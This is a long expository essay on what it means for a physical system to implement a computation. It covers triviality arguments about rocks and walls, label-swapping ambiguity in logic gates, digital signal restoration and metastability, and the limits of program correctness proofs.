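The scratched rock is a harder case for Copeland than the wall. Its labels follow a rule that can be stated beforehand, and they are correct for every pair of numbers. The rock has no registers for carrying digits, so it does not execute the school method of addition. But a specification that treated addition as a single step would not require such registers.

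Scheutz tries to show that a wall can be an honest model of any finite-state automaton. He treats the wall's surface as its input and its interior as its internal state. In each short interval, he labels the surface with the symbol the automaton is reading and the interior with the state the automaton's rule gives. He argues that the labels are not devised after the event, because the recipe covers every possible input string. The labelling exists only for the string that arrives, so he calls the counterfactual requirement "vacuously satisfied". He also doubts that the requirement is fair, since even a PC stops working correctly in a strong magnetic field.

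These replies are weak. Copeland wants one labelling that works for different inputs, and the recipe produces a new labelling for each. The PC fails only in unusual surroundings, whereas the wall never had any transitions that depended on the automaton's input. But Scheutz is right that a finite-state automaton specifies very little about what its states and inputs are, which makes it hard to say when an interpretation of it is nonstandard. He concludes that any theory that only correlates physical states with abstract ones will be vulnerable to a clever choice of physical states.

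### Natural groupings

Arbitrary mappings are possible when any physical states can be grouped under one label. One could require that states with the same label have something physical in common. In the calculator's circuits, for example, every voltage above a certain level is labelled 1. A mapping that labels rocks by the sum of the numbers scratched on them would fail this requirement, because a rock scratched with 47 and 38 and a rock scratched with 80 and 5 would both be labelled 85 but have no relevant physical feature in common.

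Even the calculator supports Chalmers's doubt that an objective line separates natural from unnatural states. A 7 may be a pattern of voltages in one part of it, a pattern of charges in another and three dark segments on the display. A strict requirement of physical similarity would exclude the calculator, and a looser one would need a rule for which similarities matter. Such requirements also pose a problem for functionalists, who usually hold that functional descriptions are independent of physical detail. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Triviality arguments against functionalism*, argues that functionalists can resist the triviality arguments, but only by giving up some of this independence.

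Perhaps the system's own behavior can determine which similarities matter. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, illustrate this with a transistor. An observer can choose to call a high voltage "1", but that choice doesn't affect whether the voltage opens the next gate. In their account, the observer is free to choose the labels, but experiments constrain the choice of variables. They think the system's dynamics can settle the choice of grain.

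One measure for choosing the grain is effective information, which indicates how well a system's present state, set by intervention, distinguishes among its possible next states. For the four-state counter, setting each number equally often gives 2 bits, because each number has its own successor. If we group 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, the groups alternate, and the measure is 1 bit. If we group 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, each group is equally likely to be followed by itself or by the other group, so the measure is 0. This gives us a reason to reject the last grouping that doesn't depend on taste.

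But this measure does not exclude arbitrary mappings. A clock whose states we label 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 and so on also scores 2 bits, because the measure depends only on the transitions among the labeled groups, not on what the members of each group have in common. We can use it to find which of several groupings carries the most information about what happens next, but a strange grouping that follows the counter's rule perfectly scores as well as a natural one.

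### Simple mappings

Chrisley imagines defending the claim that a steel ball is running Mycin, an expert system, with a description that matches states of the ball to states of the program. The description takes up a thousand times as much disk space as Mycin itself, and he could use it to say how Mycin would answer any question. He concludes that he, rather than the ball, would be implementing Mycin.

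The same complaint applies to the zero-printing device that supposedly tests for primality, since the object isn't doing the computing if the mapping is. Manheim (2024) makes this point in *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* with a list of whole numbers. If each number N is labeled with the Nth step of any program, the list "runs" the program as well as a rock does, but writing the labels requires running the program somewhere else.

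Manheim uses an idea from computational complexity theory called a reduction, which turns one problem into another. A reduction is useful only if the conversion takes less work than solving the original problem. If solving a problem of size n from scratch takes T(n) steps, and encoding it into an object and decoding the result takes M(n) steps, then the object contributes to the solution only if M(n) is well below T(n). For example, multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² single-digit products. With a calculator, the user presses about 2n keys and reads at most 2n digits, so the calculator performs most of the computation. A rock labeled with the products contributes nothing, because whoever labels it has to work out the products first.

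This test works less well for addition. Adding two n-digit numbers on paper takes about n steps, which is no more than typing them in. The scratched rock needs only a short, fast mapping ("add the two numbers"), so limiting the mapping's length or running time does not exclude the rock. A stricter limit, requiring the mapping to translate each digit independently of all the others, does exclude it, because such a mapping cannot carry and so cannot turn 47 and 38 into 85. That mapping is still enough for reading a calculator's display. The right limit evidently depends on the computation.

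A mapping can also be complicated even when it uses a simple operation. In the discussion below his post, Manheim describes how one might match a sandstorm to a mind. For example, the positions of some grains might give the bits 0110, and some bits describing the mind might be 1100. Writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 elsewhere gives the key 1010. Combining the key with the sand's bits in the same way gives back 1100. The operation is simple, but everything about the mind comes from the key, so any measure of simplicity has to include stored keys and tables.

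Another participant suggested comparing the length of the shortest program that prints the description of the mind with the length of the shortest program that prints it when given the sand's data. If the lengths are nearly equal, the sand contributes almost nothing. This measure depends somewhat on the programming language, which hardly matters for very long descriptions but can matter a good deal for short ones.

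Manheim also claims that labelling the steps of arbitrary programs would require solving the halting problem, the task of determining in advance whether a program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can do this in general. But Manheim's claim is too strong, because one can run a program and label each step as it happens without knowing whether the program will stop.

One reader objected that a mapping does not move the popcorn or the molecules in the wall, and that a brain can think without anyone constructing a mapping first. This is a good objection to the idea that an object computes only after someone has interpreted it, but it does not affect a criterion that requires only that a sufficiently simple mapping exists.

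### Function

On Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate vehicles according to a rule. A mechanism is a set of parts organized so that their activities together produce some result. Vehicles are items such as strings of digits, and the rule concerns only the differences between them, so they can consist of voltages or beads. Ma and Kanai add that Piccinini identifies a state by its role within the mechanism, not by an observer's label. The rock and the solar system have states and causes, but neither has the function of manipulating digits, as a calculator does. Someone may give the rock a function by using it as a paperweight, but that function does not involve manipulating vehicles according to a rule.

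Function also explains mistakes. If a fault stops the calculator from carrying, it shows 75 for 47 + 38. Like the counter with the broken wire, it now correctly follows a different rule, but on the mechanistic account it is a faulty adder because its function is to add.

Campbell and Yang object that Piccinini's account depends on a theory of functions that exist objectively, and they call the assumption that someone can supply one "heroic". Many theories explain functions by history. For example, a heart is for pumping blood because pumping helped its owners' ancestors to survive, and a calculator is for adding because someone designed it to add. Piccinini's theory instead ties functions to the contributions that things regularly make to the goals of organisms. Suppose a freak accident assembled a perfect copy of the calculator on an uninhabited planet. The copy would have no designer or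 history and would contribute to no organism's goals, so on either kind of theory it would have no function and would not compute, even though its circuits would respond to every key just as the original's do.

### Use

Horsman and colleagues ask how someone uses the object, which avoids the need for a theory of functions. A user encodes the abstract problem in a physical state, lets the object change, and decodes the final state as an answer. With the calculator, the user encodes the problem by pressing keys and decodes the answer by reading the display. The object's physics must be understood well enough beforehand for the user to rely on the answer. Putnam's mapping fails this requirement because the person who labels the rock's states must already know the abstract result, so they learn nothing new by decoding them.

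A rock can still become a computer on this view. A small warm rock cools roughly exponentially, so someone who needed values of an exponential function could heat it, wait, and read its temperature. The rock would then be a crude analogue computer, but only until that person stopped using it as one. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, accepts a similar consequence for all digital computers. He says they literally compute, but only because someone has assigned labels to their internal states, and that computing is therefore not intrinsic to them.

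Campbell and Yang mention a laptop on a planet whose only intelligent inhabitants are ants too weak to press its keys. The laptop would still respond correctly if something did press them. Chrisley makes a related point against Searle: whether anyone interprets an object in a certain way depends on observers, but whether it could be interpreted that way need not depend on them if interpretation is constrained enough. Ma and Kanai add that the choice of encoding doesn't change how the device responds to intervention. These points show that much of what makes a calculator useful is there without a user, though they don't refute the encoding-decoding account. Some of the disagreement is about whether to call that part computation.

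Dependence on users is a more serious problem for a theory of mind. Sprevak notes that cognitive science aims to explain the mind in non-mental terms, which it cannot do if computation depends on users' beliefs and interests. Horsman and colleagues reduce the problem by allowing users that are not conscious. But someone who thinks that a brain computes must still say what uses the brain's states as answers, and explain this use without assuming the mind that the computation was supposed to explain.

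### The rock, the calculator and its accidental copy

Every requirement counts an ordinary calculator in use as adding. The scratched rock and the accidental copy of the calculator separate them:

| Requirement | Does the scratched rock add? | Does the accidental copy add? | Facts needed beyond the object's own physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mapping that matches | Yes | Yes | None |
| Separate parts | No | Yes | None, if "separate" has a physical meaning |
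| Causes, with specified inputs and outputs | No, if the answer must appear on a display | Yes | Which physical events count as inputs and outputs |
| Honest model of an algorithm | Depends on the architecture specified | Yes | None, if it is enough that someone could state the labels beforehand |
| Natural groupings | No | Yes | Which physical similarities matter |
| Simple mapping | No, if the mapping may not carry | Yes | How to measure simplicity, and where to set the limit |
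| Function | No | No | Design, past selection or the goals of organisms |
| Use | No, because the decoder would do the adding | No | A user who encodes and decodes |

Only the requirements about function and use can be met by one calculator but not by a physically identical one. This is a serious drawback for a computational functionalist, because an exact copy of a person's brain might then lack a mind because of its past or because nothing was using it. An engineer has less reason to object, because a device's purpose makes 75 a wrong answer to 47 + 38. The two can agree if they use the calculator's purpose to judge whether its behavior is right or wrong, and determine which operation it carries out from its parts, their causal connections and a mapping too simple to perform the computation itself.

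## How voltages become symbols, and why one circuit can compute several functions

The mapping for the two-flip-flop counter could ignore voltages between 0.8 and 2.0 volts because the circuit's designers keep settled voltages out of that range. Their methods let a device with continuously varying voltages follow a rule about bits almost perfectly. But even if a circuit never makes a mistake, the same gate can count as AND or as OR depending on how we read its voltages.

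### Voltage bands and restoration

The counter's two thresholds are those of LVTTL, a common standard for chips with a 3.3-volt supply. It sets tighter limits for the gate that sends a signal than for the gate that receives it:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| The sender must produce | at most 0.4 volts | at least 2.4 volts |
| The receiver must recognise | anything up to 0.8 volts | anything from 2.0 volts |

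The two rows differ by 0.4 volts in each column. This difference is the noise margin, the amount by which interference on the wire can shift the voltage without changing the bit. The range between 0.8 and 2.0 volts is the forbidden zone, where a receiver may read the bit as 0 or 1.

Noise would still build up if each gate passed on exactly the voltage it received. Suppose a signal crosses 100 wires and each adds a random error of about 0.1 volts. The errors partly cancel, but the total would typically be about 1 volt, more than twice the margin. Digital gates prevent this by restoring the signal. Whether a gate receives 0.1 or 0.7 volts, its output stays within the sender's limits, so the error from one wire does not carry over to the next.

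To restore signals, a gate has to amplify differences in the forbidden zone. Inputs of 0.8 and 2.0 volts are 1.2 volts apart, but their outputs must be at least 2.0 volts apart. On average, the output therefore changes at least about 1.7 times as much as the input across that zone, and it hardly changes near the two ends of the input range.

The bouncing droplet has no such mechanism. In Dehghani's model, the difference between two stored wave patterns shrinks by the same factor at every bounce. If the difference starts at 100 times the smallest detectable size, it becomes undetectable after about 4.6 decay times. A flip-flop holds its bit as long as it has power, because the circuit keeps pushing the voltages back into their bands.

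Dehghani also adds noise to the matching condition. Let B_i be the region of physical states that stands for abstract state i, and let ε be the size of the uncertainty. Any two regions must lie more than 2ε apart, so that noise cannot make a state in one look like a state in the other. If we write N(B_i) for the region widened by ε on every side, and g(i) for the state that the abstract rule gives after i, the condition is

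F(N(B_i)) ⊆ N(B_g(i)).

Everything in the widened region for i must end up in the widened region for its successor. In LVTTL, the regions are the sender's bands, ε is 0.4 volts, and the widened regions are the receiver's bands. The standard is stricter than this formula because it requires the output to land in the sender's narrower band, which leaves room for noise on the next wire.

No circuit meets the condition with certainty, because random thermal noise occasionally produces a very large voltage. Dehghani therefore gives a second version, in which the system reaches the right region with probability at least 1 − δ. A computer circuit with a 100-megahertz clock makes about 3 × 10^15 transitions a year, so δ must be roughly 3 × 10^−18 to keep the chance of any error in that year below 1%.

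### Clocks and metastability

A voltage still crosses the forbidden zone whenever a bit changes. This is harmless if designers leave enough time between ticks for every voltage to settle. A flip-flop's control wire must also hold steady briefly before and after each tick.

Inside the counter this is easy to arrange, since the outputs change just after one tick and settle long before the next. But if we add a "hold" button, someone can press it just as a tick occurs, and a flip-flop may then sample a voltage that is halfway through changing. The flip-flop's output can then hover between the two values for an unpredictable time, which engineers call metastability.

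A typical flip-flop stores its bit in a loop of two inverters, which are gates that turn high into low and low into high. If the first output is high, it keeps the second low, which keeps the first high. The reverse arrangement is equally stable. The loop also has an unstable balance point, where both outputs sit at a middle voltage. A small displacement v from this point grows as v·e^(t/τ), where τ is a time constant of the circuit, often a fraction of a nanosecond. The flip-flop therefore takes longer to settle the closer it starts to the balance point.

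To be undecided after a time t, the flip-flop must have started within a range around the balance point that shrinks as e^(−t/τ). Engineers therefore estimate the average time between failures as

e^(t/τ) / (T · f_c · f_d),

where f_c is the clock rate, f_d is the rate at which the input changes, and T is the width of the interval around a tick in which a change causes trouble. For example, let τ be 0.2 nanoseconds and T be 0.1 nanoseconds, with a 100-megahertz clock and an input that changes a million times a second. Changes then fall in the dangerous interval about 10,000 times a second. If the rest of the circuit waits 5 nanoseconds before using the output, it fails about once every 83 days. If it waits 10 nanoseconds, it fails about once every 16 billion years. Designers often pass an outside signal through two flip-flops in a row for this reason, which gives the first one nearly a whole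 clock period to settle.

No finite wait brings the failure rate to zero. Suppose the flip-flop ends up high if its input rises well before the tick, and low if the input rises well after it. After any fixed wait, the output voltage depends continuously on when the input rises, so as the rise moves from early to late, the voltage must pass through every value between high and low. Some timing therefore leaves the output in the forbidden zone. One gate connected to that output might then read 0 while another reads 1, which could put the counter in a state that its rule never produces. So a flip-flop with an untimed input can meet only the version of the matching condition that allows a small δ.

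### Swapping the labels

From here on, we assume that every voltage is in its band and every transition is correct. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a two-input gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high. Low means 0.2 to 0.7 volts, and high means 1.0 to 1.5 volts.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
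| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column is the truth table for AND, and the fourth is the truth table for OR. Fresco and colleagues credit the electronic engineer Ralph Slutz with essentially the same example in about 1950. (If we also let high mean 1 on the inputs and 0 on the output, the gate is NAND. Engineers do mix conventions like this within one device.)

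Their general definition starts with a list of a system's physical inputs and outputs. A labelling replaces every occurrence of a given physical quantity in the list with the same symbol. The system is "multiply specifiable" if its list has two labellings that use the same symbols but give different outputs for some input. The list is a scientific hypothesis about the device that measurements can refute, so this definition avoids the problem of Putnam's rock.

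Swapping the labels does not always change the function. An inverter is still an inverter. Logicians call such functions self-dual. Of all functions from n bits to one bit, a fraction 2^(−2^(n−1)) are self-dual, which is a quarter of those with two inputs but only 1 in 65,536 of those with five. Fresco and colleagues use this calculation to answer the suggestion that only small and uninteresting systems are indeterminate. But it counts every possible function equally, and the functions that people build circuits for are not a random sample.

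A full adder, for example, takes three bits, two digits and a carry, and produces a sum bit and a new carry. Suppose its inputs are high, low and low, and it produces a high sum and a low carry. If high is 1, this represents 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. If high is 0, it represents 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, since the carry is now 1 and the sum bit 0. Both are correct, and the same is true of every other input. A chain of full adders therefore still adds correctly after the swap, as long as the first carry input represents 0. Designers usually connect that input to a low voltage, which means 1 after the swap, so the circuit gives 86 for 47 + 38.

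Devices that compute with continuous quantities have the same ambiguity. A box whose output voltage is the sum of its two input voltages adds if the voltages stand for the numbers themselves, and multiplies if they stand for their logarithms. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir point out in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that people relied on this for centuries when they used slide rules. Sliding one part of the rule along the other adds two lengths, but the markings are logarithmic, so the user reads off a product.

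### Moving the boundary

The gate in the last table has two voltage bands, and the only choice was how to label them. Shagrir describes a gate with three bands: low (up to 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5 volts) and high (5 to 10 volts). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. Here high always means 1 and low always means 0, but the middle band can be labeled either 0 or 1.

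| Input voltages, in either order | Output voltage | Middle counted as 0 | Middle counted as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes AND if the boundary is at 5 volts and OR if it is at 2.5 volts. Both readings are correct for every possible input, including inputs that never arrive, so the counterfactual condition rules out neither. Neither reading groups unrelated physical states together, as Putnam's did, because each only divides the voltage scale at one point.

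Papayannopoulos and colleagues argue that relabelling changes only how an abstract structure is interpreted, while regrouping changes the structure itself. Their example is another three-level gate, whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle otherwise. If middle counts as 0, the gate is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. If middle counts as 1, the gate is OR. Swapping 0 and 1 can never turn XOR into OR, so this difference must come from the grouping. Swapping the labels within each grouping gives two more functions, so the gate can be described as computing any of four.

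### Two automata in one circuit

Connecting gates together does not remove the ambiguity. A chain of four of Shagrir's gates is a series of ANDs with the boundary at 5 volts and a series of ORs with the boundary at 2.5 volts. The boundary must stay the same along the whole chain, so these gates alone cannot give AND, OR, AND, OR. A designer can get this mixed series by alternating them with a second kind of gate, whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise. This second kind computes AND with either boundary. If it comes first, the chain computes AND, AND, AND, AND with the boundary at 5 volts and AND, OR, AND, OR with the boundary at 2.5 volts.

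If both inputs to the second kind of gate are at 3 volts, its output might also be at 3 volts. The gate is an AND gate whether we read 3 volts as 0 or as 1, but on the first reading it has received two 0s and produced a 0, and on the second it has received two 1s and produced a 1.

Shagrir proposes building large systems in this way. One system might implement an automaton complex enough for a mind, along with another automaton that has as many gates and as much memory. Or it might implement the same automaton twice, in two different states at once, so that one mind sees a red ball and the other sees a blue one. He expects that engineers could build such systems but offers no proof.

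His examples contain only gates for which this works. A general-purpose circuit also needs inverters or something equivalent, and no gate can be an inverter on both readings. When its input is in the middle band, its output would have to be high if middle counts as 0 and low if middle counts as 1, and no voltage is both. Adding more bands does not help as long as each reading divides the voltage scale at a single point.

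If a reading may join bands that are not next to each other, each wire can carry two independent bits, and a designer can choose both functions of every gate freely. Suppose four bands are numbered 0 to 3. The first reading counts bands 2 and 3 as 1, the second counts bands 1 and 3 as 1, and the inverter turns band k into band 3 − k. But the second reading groups bands 0 and 2 without band 1, which lies between them. Shagrir answers critics of arbitrary groupings by pointing out that his construction does not join different types of state with "or". This is true of his own gates but not of the extended ones, so two complete and independent minds in one set of wires would probably need groupings of the kind his critics reject.

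Chalmers accepts that one system can implement two automata that are each sufficient for a mind, and suggests that a powerful computer running two AI programs might do so. Shagrir's circuits are a stranger case, because the same voltages implement both automata at the same moments, whereas two programs would normally use different parts of memory or run at different times.

### The multiple-computations theorem

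In *The physics of implementing logic*, Hemmo and Shenker (2019) call a modest version of Putnam's claim the "multiple-computations theorem". The theorem states that, whatever requirements one sets for implementation, some systems that meet them implement more than one computation during the same physical process. Their main example is Shagrir's three-level gate.

A second paper by Hemmo and Shenker, *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* (2022), derives a stronger claim from statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with many parts. A macrostate is a set of microstates (exact physical states) that share some property, such as a certain energy distribution. There are infinitely many ways to divide the continuum of microstates into macrostates, and fundamental physics does not single out any of them. Physics determines how the microstate changes,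 but a computation also requires a choice of macrostates to call 0 and 1. Each system therefore implements infinitely many computations.

This derivation assumes the simple mapping account, which allows any division of the microstates. Someone who requires separate parts or natural groupings will reject most of the infinitely many computations. The modest version still holds under these requirements, but it relies on examples such as Shagrir's, and Hemmo and Shenker at first leave open whether it is strictly a theorem.

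They also use it against Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. They describe a device with two elements, each of which goes from low to middle, and from middle or high to low. If middle counts as 1, each element is an inverter. The input can be recovered from the output, so the principle sets no minimum for the heat released. If middle counts as 0, the output is always 0, so the input bit has been erased and the principle does set a minimum. The principle therefore implies that the same process both has and lacks a minimum, which is impossible.

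One reply is that if the principle concerns the merging of physical states, the minimum heat depends on which voltage bands the inputs occupy, not on their labels. A low input leads to a middle output, and a high input leads to a low one. Both outputs count as 0 on the second reading, but their voltages still differ, so a record of the input remains and nothing has been physically erased. Middle and high inputs both lead to low, so those states merge whichever labels we use. The example still refutes versions of the principle that apply directly to the abstract function.

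### Letting content decide

Shagrir distinguishes between implementing a function and computing it. In his view, the three-level gate implements both AND and OR but typically computes only one, and which one depends on what its states represent. Sprevak also holds that what a system's states represent determines what it computes. Papayannopoulos and colleagues place the philosopher Michael Rescorla among the pragmatists, who think that the relevant computation depends on what scientists are trying to explain.

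Content gives the right answer for the slide rule, which multiplies because its lengths represent logarithms. It is less helpful for telling AND from OR. Suppose a two-band gate in a burglar alarm has two inputs, one for each of two windows. Each input is high when its window is closed and low when it is open. The output is high when both windows are closed and low when at least one is open. We now know what every voltage represents, but we also need to know which voltage means "true". The gate computes AND (whether both windows are closed) if high means "true", and OR (whether at least one is open) if low does.

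So facts about windows are not enough to settle which function the circuit computes, and the content that settles it must be logical or mathematical. Papayannopoulos and colleagues note that the usual examples of this ambiguity concern truth values, numbers or sets. A designer can specify such content in a manual. For a neuron, a theory of representation would have to explain why one firing rate means "true" and another "false", and philosophers do not agree on such a theory.

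A computational functionalist like Chalmers cannot give the semantic answer either. He specifies computations without mentioning what their states represent, because he wants computation to explain the mind. Shagrir accepts this and concludes that implementing an automaton is probably not sufficient for a mind.

### Letting the surroundings decide

Piccinini looks instead at how a computing mechanism interacts with its immediate surroundings, such as a keyboard and display, or sense receptors and muscle fibres. If a three-level gate controls a robot's arm, and the arm moves whenever the output is above 2.5 volts, the middle and high bands have the same effect. That gives us a reason to group them and call the gate OR.

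Shagrir replies that this works for that robot but not in general. In another robot, the middle band might produce a small movement and the high band a large one. We could then count small movements either as movement or as no movement, so the arm's behavior would be as ambiguous as the gate's. We could prevent this by specifying the movements physically, but then a robot with metal arms could never perform the same computation as a person with biological ones.

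Research on locusts shows how much the surroundings can contribute. The locust's lobula giant movement detector is a neuron that responds to approaching objects. Its firing rate peaks shortly after the object reaches a certain angular size on the retina, and this usually triggers an escape. Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues considered whether the neuron adds or multiplies two signals, one related to the object's angular size and the other to its angular velocity. Sums of the two did not fit the recorded firing rates. In their model, the neuron's input branches compress the velocity signal logarithmically, and the two signals add where the branches meet. The place where the output spikes start then turns the sum into an approximate exponential, so the neuron as a whole multiplies the signals by adding logarithms.

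Fresco and colleagues think this settles what the whole neuron does, but not what happens where the branches meet. That part both adds and multiplies. Its neighbours use the multiplication, but other neighbours could use the addition, perhaps at the same time. Fresco and colleagues speculate that brains widely use single structures for several purposes in this way, but offer no evidence. They also acknowledge that the neighbours' own computations may be ambiguous. In that case, we can say only that one part computes a certain function relative to another part computing a certain other function.

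Hemmo and Shenker argue that this leads to a regress. A system interacts with its environment in several ways at once, for example electrically and gravitationally, and each interaction links different macrostates of the two. To choose among the system's macrostates, we would first have to choose among the environment's, which would require a further environment, and so on. They stop the regress with an identity theory, on which certain macrostates of the brain are experiences. An observer then sees a laptop as running a word processor because those brain macrostates interact with some of the laptop's macrostates and not others. But they acknowledge that on this view a computational description of the mind is only a convenience, so computation doesn't explain anything about the mind.

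The regress is convincing only if every way of grouping the environment's states is as good as every other. Suppose the three-level gate's only connection is to a lamp that lights above 5 volts. Because of its circuit, the lamp is dark whether the output is low or middle, which gives us a reason to draw the boundary at 5 volts that does not depend on an observer. But the lamp's behavior does not determine whether light means 1 or 0. Surroundings can therefore settle some cases of regrouping, when they respond to only one of the boundaries, but they do not settle the choice between AND and OR under relabelling.

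### Computing only what the readings share

Perhaps the gate computes only what AND and OR have in common. Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo have come closest to this position. Papayannopoulos and colleagues report that both treat the most basic structure as the computational one. For a three-level gate, that structure is the table with all three bands. Both accept that content may be needed to determine which logical function a gate performs, but deny that this is a question about computation.

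Dewhurst identifies the basic structure by physical properties such as specific voltages. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, and so would two electrical AND gates that work at different voltages. Coelho Mollo avoids this problem by using an abstract structure that devices made of different materials can share.

Fresco and colleagues also reject the suggestion that scientists simply say a gate computes "AND or OR". They agree that this predicts the gate's behavior, but think it is less informative than either answer alone and would end an investigation too early. For a two-band gate, though, we can describe what the two answers share without using "or". One of the two values appears at the output only when both inputs have it. This description leaves out only which value is called 1. And the locust researchers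 could have discovered the logarithmic compression and the exponential without deciding what to call the step in between.

Ma and Kanai make a similar idea a condition on any computational theory of consciousness. A computational property that matters to consciousness, they argue, must stay the same when someone relabels the system's variables without changing their structure. They compare this to swapping the axes on which a triangle is drawn, which changes the coordinates of its corners but not its angles. The structure that AND and OR gates share meets this condition, but the property of being an AND gate does not.

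Regrouping is harder to handle this way. The full three-band table implies both the AND and OR readings, so it is a natural candidate for what the gate really computes. But Shagrir objects that tying minds to the most detailed automaton a system implements would be ad hoc, because a person would then lose their mind if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable levels instead of two. The objection is strongest if the third level makes no difference to any other neuron. If other neurons respond to it, the two-level description omits part of how the brain works, and it is less obvious that the person's mind would be unaffected.

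## What a correctness proof says about the machine that runs the program

Engineers seldom need to ask whether a gate computes AND or OR, because they chose the labels themselves. They can also specify what a program should do and try to prove that it does this for every input, which is called program verification. Boyer and Moore, in *Program Verification*, describe it as using mathematics to debug software and its specifications. The idea dates from the 1940s, when Alan Turing and John von Neumann each showed how to prove a small program correct. According to McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, both used a method that Robert Floyd generalized in 1967.

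A proof is mathematical, but a program runs on a physical machine that can overheat. In the late 1980s this difference led to an angry dispute about whether anyone can verify a program at all.

### A three-line program

This program exchanges the values of two variables without using a third:

```
X := X + Y
Y := X − Y
X := X − Y
```

*Hoare Logic, Part II*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the program a specification consisting of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition is that X = m and Y = n before the program runs, where m and n can be any numbers. The postcondition is that X = n and Y = m, which should be true when the program finishes.

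The proof uses a rule from the logic that Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced. For a condition to hold after the assignment X := E, the same condition with E written in place of X must hold before it. We can therefore start from the postcondition and work backwards:

| Point in the program | What must be true there |
|---|---|
| After line 3 | X = n and Y = m |
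| Before line 3 | X − Y = n and Y = m |
| Before line 2 | X − (X − Y) = n and X − Y = m |
| Before line 1 | (X + Y) − ((X + Y) − Y) = n and (X + Y) − Y = m |

Algebra reduces the last row to Y = n and X = m, which is the precondition. So the program meets its specification for every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody will ever test.

The algebra assumes that numbers can be as large as we like. Real machines have a largest integer, which Hoare calls max, and he shows that one can state as an explicit axiom what happens at max + 1. He distinguishes three treatments. Suppose that max is 255, and that X starts at 200 and Y at 100, so that their sum is too large:

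| What the machine does above 255 | X after line 1 | Y after line 2 | X after line 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wraps round, so that 256 becomes 0 | 44 | 200 | 100 | Correct |
| Stays at 255 | 255 | 155 | 100 | Y is wrong |
| Stops | – | – | – | The program never finishes |

The proof still works on a machine that wraps round in both addition and subtraction, because (X + Y) − Y still equals X, but it fails on a machine that stays at 255. The machine that stops does not violate the specification, because this kind of postcondition describes the state only if the program finishes. Proving that it finishes is a separate task.

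In *Software Specification Exercises*, Ferreira verifies a more ordinary exchange that copies x to a spare variable t, then y to x, and then t to y. It does no arithmetic, so it works on all three machines. Even for a three-line program, a proof of correctness therefore depends on a model of the machine as well as on the program and its specification.

### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that verification would fail for a reason unrelated to hardware. They argued that a proof on its own settles little, and that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because others read its proof, restate it, use it and find new proofs. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the mistake. When American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results,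 neither group could find an error in the other's proof. Confidence shifted to the American result only when a third group also obtained it.

De Millo and colleagues thought that proofs about programs would never get this attention because they are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". But they predicted that the message would never appear, since every large program has faults.

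Many programmers sympathised. One, who had spent ten years on statistical and econometric software, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that he could not recall any case where a proof would have been useful.

Proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a formal proof against a fixed set of rules, have since answered much of this objection. Barwise had already suggested in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) that automatic checking might weed out faulty proofs. He added that programs written with verification in mind are easier to verify, and that the proofs rarely need much ingenuity. With a proof assistant, people still have to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, but not the 20,000 lines. They also have to trust the checker, and that trust comes partly from its small core of rules and partly from the many people who have used it. A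 social process of the kind De Millo and colleagues described therefore still matters, but people now apply it to one checker instead of thousands of separate proofs.

Language models have also begun to write the proofs. A benchmark published in September 2025 tested off-the-shelf models on about 12,500 formal specifications, each requiring a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose verifier fills in many proof steps automatically, but on only 27% in the proof assistant Lean. Nobody has to trust the model, because the proof checker will reject a bad proof, but someone still has to make sure that the theorem it proved isn't weaker than the one they wanted.

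De Millo and colleagues argued that when a program fails to match its specification, its developers may change either one, and after several rounds the two are no longer independent checks on each other. They also noted that people's requirements are informal and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. They mention the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. A proof assistant can't check whether someone copied those rates down correctly.

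### Proving the wrong thing

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar was picking up its own signals reflected from the moon, which had risen. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) uses this false alarm to argue that a correctness proof would not have helped. The system's designers would have based both the program and the specification on their model of the world, in which the moon did not reflect radar.

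Smith explains how a program can be proved correct and still be useless. Suppose someone wants a program that factors a number C, and specifies that it must produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. They prove that their program meets the specification, then enter 14, and it returns 1 and 14. If they add that neither A nor B may be 1, the next version may return −1 and −14, which also meets the new specification.

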